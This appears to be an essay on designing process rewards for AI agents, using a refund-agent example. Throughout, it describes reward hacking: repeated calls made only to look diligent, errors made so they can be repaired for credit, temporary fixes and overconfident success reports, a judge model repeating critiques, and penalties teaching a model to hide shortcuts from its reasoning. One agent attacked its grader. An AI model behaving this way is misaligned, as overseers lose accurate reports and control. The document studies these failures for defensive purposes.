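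An agent can look diligent by making repeated calls. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that search agents trained with rewards for correct formatting and correct answers came to rely on a narrow set of tools and made calls whose results had no influence on their reasoning. A refund agent could similarly learn to open the account after every timeout and then pay again regardless of what the account shows. The process score in the previous section would encourage this, because it gave its highest mark to an agent that opened the account, overlooked the refund and paid again.

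An agent can repeat itself without gaming the reward. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues found that without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, with a repetition rate above 80%. Their reward already gave nothing to rollouts with four identical calls, so the agent was probably not repeating itself to earn more.

Chen and colleagues gave agents no credit for stopping when no solution exists, because they predicted that such credit would make agents give up early. A calculation supports their prediction. In the last phase of their training, a quarter of the scenarios have no solution. If a correct stop earned 1, an agent that stopped immediately in every task would average 0.25, while an agent that always tried, and passed 20% of the solvable tasks, would average 0.15. The trainer can reduce this incentive by giving credit for stopping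 only when the log shows that the agent has tried the available routes.

Li and Shi provide the clearest evidence of agents learning to do nothing. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with five step signals, using three runs for each. One signal only deducted points for proof steps that caused an error and gave no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. When credit for progress was added to the penalty, two runs collapsed and the third reached 100% success. The three signals without a penalty kept working in every run.

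Penalties can work when the agent also earns a reward for success. On TerminalBench, Li and Shi penalised destructive commands and reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per rollout. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent did not become passive. The success rate was low both with the penalty (9.7%) and without it (12.2%), and the difference was within the variation between runs.

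They draw four design rules from these experiments:

- Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
- Keep final success as the main reward.
- Pair each penalty with credit for the correct action.
- Make sure the agent sometimes takes the correct action, and choose a target that is hard to game.

For the refund agent, the trainer could reward checking the account and penalise making a second payment without checking it. Penalising "unproductive" steps would be a mistake, because checking the account changes nothing and could be counted as unproductive.

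Even agents never trained on a recovery signal make temporary fixes. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues graded repairs to production software with two sets of checks. Outcome checks tested the service under continuing traffic after the agent finished. Safety checks restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again. They also confirmed that the agent had stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact. In 782 failed rollouts, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger.

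Of the 3,000 rollouts, 2,129 passed the outcome checks, but only 1,139 also passed the safety checks. A trainer who rewards the state of the service right after a repair would therefore reinforce many repairs that are temporary or harmful. The study tested only finished agents, so the claim that training would make these repairs more common is a prediction.

### Errors made in order to repair them

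Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for success and 0.2 for each repair. An agent that makes five unnecessary payments and reverses each one earns 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as an agent that completes the task. With ten such repairs, it earns twice as much. An agent that completes the task can also make and repair one unnecessary error to earn 1.2. If half of a group does this and the other half completes the task without errors, the normalized advantages are +1 and −1, and a smaller reward per repair would not change them.

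The trainer has a private record of which fault was injected, so it can reward only the repair of that fault, and at most once. But a process reward model (PRM) that adds up progress over a rollout doesn't have this record unless the trainer supplies it.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a more general solution, potential-based shaping. The trainer gives every situation s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each step for the change in potential:

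step reward = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the rewards along any path add up to the last potential minus the first, so a path that returns to its starting point earns zero. In the refund example, the potential is the agent's value estimate. An agent that has already found the refund is at 0.90. If it pays again, it drops to 0.10 and loses 0.80, and if it reverses the payment, it gains 0.80 back. Five such loops earn zero in total. A rule that counts only the gains would give 0.80 per loop, or 4.0 in total, so the trainer has to count the losses too.

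Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of reward never changes which behaviour is best, even if the potential is inaccurate. The proof assumes that the potential depends only on the situation and that every rollout ends with the same potential, usually zero. If the final potential varies, the agent also earns reward for the situation in which it stops.

If the description of the situation contains only the current balance, an agent can pay twice, reverse the extra payment, and return to the same situation without penalty. The trainer should therefore include the ledger in the description.

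Potential-based shaping is also limited under GRPO. All rollouts in a group start from the same situation, so if they also end with a potential of zero, their total shaping rewards are identical. Adding these totals to the rollouts' rewards therefore can't help a zero-variance group. Shaping can only help if the training method assigns credit to individual steps. Li and Shi point out that the proof shows which step rewards are safe but doesn't show which ones are useful.

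### Learned scorers

The best-known argument against rewarding models with a PRM comes from the January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its developers gave three reasons for abandoning PRMs. First, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it was hard to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels did not scale. Third, they found that a learned PRM inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining it took extra resources and complicated the training.

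*Stop Summation*, published in April 2025, attributed part of the problem to adding up the scores of later steps. It instead valued each step by the lowest score from that step onwards. On mathematics problems, this gave results comparable to training on checked answers, with 30% as many training steps. Adding up the scores made training collapse almost immediately. Including checked answers for a tenth of the data reduced the gaming further.

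Suppose a PRM gives the refund agent 0.9 for each sensible step and 0.1 for a second payment. An agent that opens the account and closes the case has a sum of 1.8 and a minimum of 0.9. An agent that pays again, reverses the payment and closes the case has a sum of 1.9 and a minimum of 0.1. The unnecessary error raises the sum but lowers the minimum. With the minimum, the reversal still earns credit as a step, because the lowest score from that point onwards is 0.9.

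A trainer who scores whole rollouts by their minimum loses that benefit, because the score stays at 0.1 whether or not the agent reverses the payment. The minimum is also sensitive to the PRM's mistakes. If the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good steps, a flawless 40-step rollout has an 87% chance of at least one low score, compared with 23% for a 5-step rollout. This could encourage an agent to stop early.

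In 2026, Wang and colleagues saw a learned process reward fail when they trained their judge models for longer. They had replaced recall with a measure that also penalises superfluous critiques, and had trained a second model to predict the process reward where human critiques were missing. Late in training, the judge model's responses became extremely long because it had learned to repeat identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repetition first, which blocks this exploit but not others.

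Their standard reward gives credit for the process only when the final judgement is correct, but in describing this run they don't say whether that rule applied. The model was also judging answers, not using tools. Still, the result shows that a process reward can rise while the outcome it should support gets worse.

A learned scorer can also fail without the agent exploiting it. Li and Shi compared a programmed rule with a model's judgement of its own rule violations in customer-service tasks. The model caught every violation the rule caught, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. Training with the rule reduced violations to 0.38 per rollout, compared with 0.94 when the model judged itself. Freezing the judge made no difference, so Li and Shi attribute the gap to its false alarms. Average task success was 33% with the rule, probably because only one of three runs succeeded, and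 zero in every run with self-judgement.

### Rewarding what the agent writes

A reward for noticing a fault usually depends on what the agent writes, and training pressure can affect a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the reasoning.

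Terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with them became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

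This is only indirect evidence, because the penalty discouraged mentioning something bad, whereas a noticing reward encourages mentioning something good. Still, it suggests that training can change what a model writes more easily than what it does. A refund agent rewarded for writing "the payment may have gone through" could learn to write this after every timeout and then pay again. A penalty for false alarms could instead teach the agent to leave out real doubts.

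The trainer can avoid both problems by rewarding the action that should follow from noticing the fault, such as opening the account before paying. The agent's written reasoning then remains useful for measurement, because the agent gains nothing by changing it. The trainer can still reward the agent's final report to the customer for accuracy by checking it against the record of what happened.

### Fault generators

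A fault generator is a program or model that creates new faults. If it is trained on the fault score, it will learn to produce faults that score highly for any reason, including mistakes in the scorer. For example, if it is rewarded for the spread of PRM scores, it could learn to write garbled error messages that the PRM scores erratically. This is a prediction for tool-using agents, since Mead and colleagues' evidence comes from mazes. In those mazes, MNA needed its rule for never-solved levels to exclude impossible ones.

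Even a perfect measurement of learnability can reward useless faults. If a fault blocks every route in a random half of the rollouts and the agent otherwise always passes, the fault's learnability is 0.25, although the agent has nothing to learn from it.

One remedy is to accept a fault only if a scripted solution works in every test. A fault that is impossible half the time has only a 0.1% chance of passing ten tests. But the trainer can't easily write a script for a fault that the generator has just invented. A more practical remedy is to let the generator vary the settings of fault types with known solutions, such as which call fails, how long an outage lasts and whether the payment went through.

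Another option is to reward the generator for the difference between two agents:

generator reward = pass rate of a reference agent − pass rate of the agent in training

An impossible fault scores zero because both agents fail, and the random fault above scores zero because both pass half the time. This two-agent comparison is similar to PAIRED, an earlier method that generates game levels and trains a second agent to compare against. Mead and colleagues note that such generators often produce too little variety and usually do worse than replaying random levels. Comparing two agents also requires full rollouts from both, which uses much of the compute that a step-level signal should save.

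### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to pay the process score only when the rollout passes. Wang and colleagues' usual reward for a correctly formatted response works this way:

wrong final judgement: reward = 0

right final judgement: reward = 1 + λ × process score

If the process score counts only when a rollout passes, an agent earns nothing for repairing its own errors in a rollout that fails. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving comparison, a progress credit that depended on eventually completing the proof was the most consistent of the five signals. However, requiring success also removes the process score from groups in which every rollout fails, where the trainer may need it most. An agent that passes can still add unnecessary repairs, so the trainer still has to limit how much each rollout can earn.

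Dropping the outcome reward is risky. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the learned process scorer, one model did slightly better than with both signals. The other model's average score fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, and its score on one benchmark fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

Hiding the checks of the environment's state from an agent makes it harder for the agent to game the grader. Fu and colleagues hid all their checks and also confirmed, for each task, that a scripted repair passed and that doing nothing failed. The refund task meets this standard only if it includes its second version, in which the payment did not go through.

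They also tested whether an agent could pass by reporting a repair that had not lasted. In a modified task, an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could hold. Agents reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 rollouts, and the hidden checks rejected all 11 reports. In each of those 11 rollouts, the agent had tried a write that happened to succeed before the fault returned, so the reports were overconfident rather than deliberately false. A trainer who accepted the agent's own test as proof of repair would have rewarded all 11.

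Hidden checks cover only the problems their designers thought of. Fu and colleagues therefore had other agents try to game each task before using it. In an earlier version, the researchers had left out required submission instructions, and one agent then attacked the grading system instead of making the repair. The grader should run where the agent can't reach it, and the task should state what counts as finished.

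Checking again after a restart catches temporary fixes, but the trainer has to choose how long to wait. Fu and colleagues graded the service for three minutes after the agent finished. Some correct repairs had not yet taken full effect when the agent stopped, for example because a queue was still emptying. Grading too soon can reject such repairs, but a longer wait lengthens every rollout. The agent also needs to know that it is responsible for confirming recovery.

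To discourage false reports, the trainer can charge for them in clean runs. Let f be the share of rollouts with a fault, a the credit for reporting a real fault and c the charge for a false alarm. An agent that reports a problem in every rollout earns on average:

f × a − (1 − f) × c

This is zero or less if c is at least a × f/(1 − f). The charge has to be at least as large as the credit if half of the rollouts have faults, and at least four times as large if 80% do.

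Group comparison can cancel this penalty. If all eight clean rollouts in a group report a problem, they form a zero-variance group, and training doesn't discourage the false reports. The penalty therefore has to be in place before the agent starts reporting problems everywhere. It should also apply only to formal reports or unnecessary actions, because penalizing doubts in the agent's reasoning could lead it to hide them, as Google's result suggests.

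A trainer can test whether the agent uses what it finds by changing the evidence. When a search agent called a result helpful, Ma and colleagues replaced the cited text with unrelated material and rewarded the agent if its confidence in that judgment fell. For the refund agent, the trainer can save the rollout just after the agent opens the account and continue it twice, once with the refund present and once with it missing. An agent that pays in both cases, or in neither, isn't using the information. This test needs only one more action per version, but the trainer has to know which piece of evidence should change the decision.

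The trainer still needs to run some full rollouts as an audit. If the process score rises over several rounds while audited success stays flat or falls, the agent may be gaming the score. Random audits can miss rare exploits. If the agent uses an exploit in 2% of rollouts, 100 audits have an 87% chance of including at least one case, but at 0.5% the chance is only 39%. The trainer should also read the rollouts with the highest process scores, where exploits are more likely to appear, and exclude them from the estimate of overall success.

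Models can help choose which rollouts to read, but they disagree about what counts as gaming. On 2,272 *Incident-Arena* rollouts, GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3% as suspicious or worse, while Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0%. Their agreement on categories was barely better than chance (kappa 0.12). They agreed more on which rollouts were the most suspicious (rank correlation 0.63), so a judge is more useful for ranking rollouts than for estimating how many are dishonest. The final decision should include at least one check that was not part of the training reward, because otherwise an exploit that earns undeserved reward would also pass the audit.
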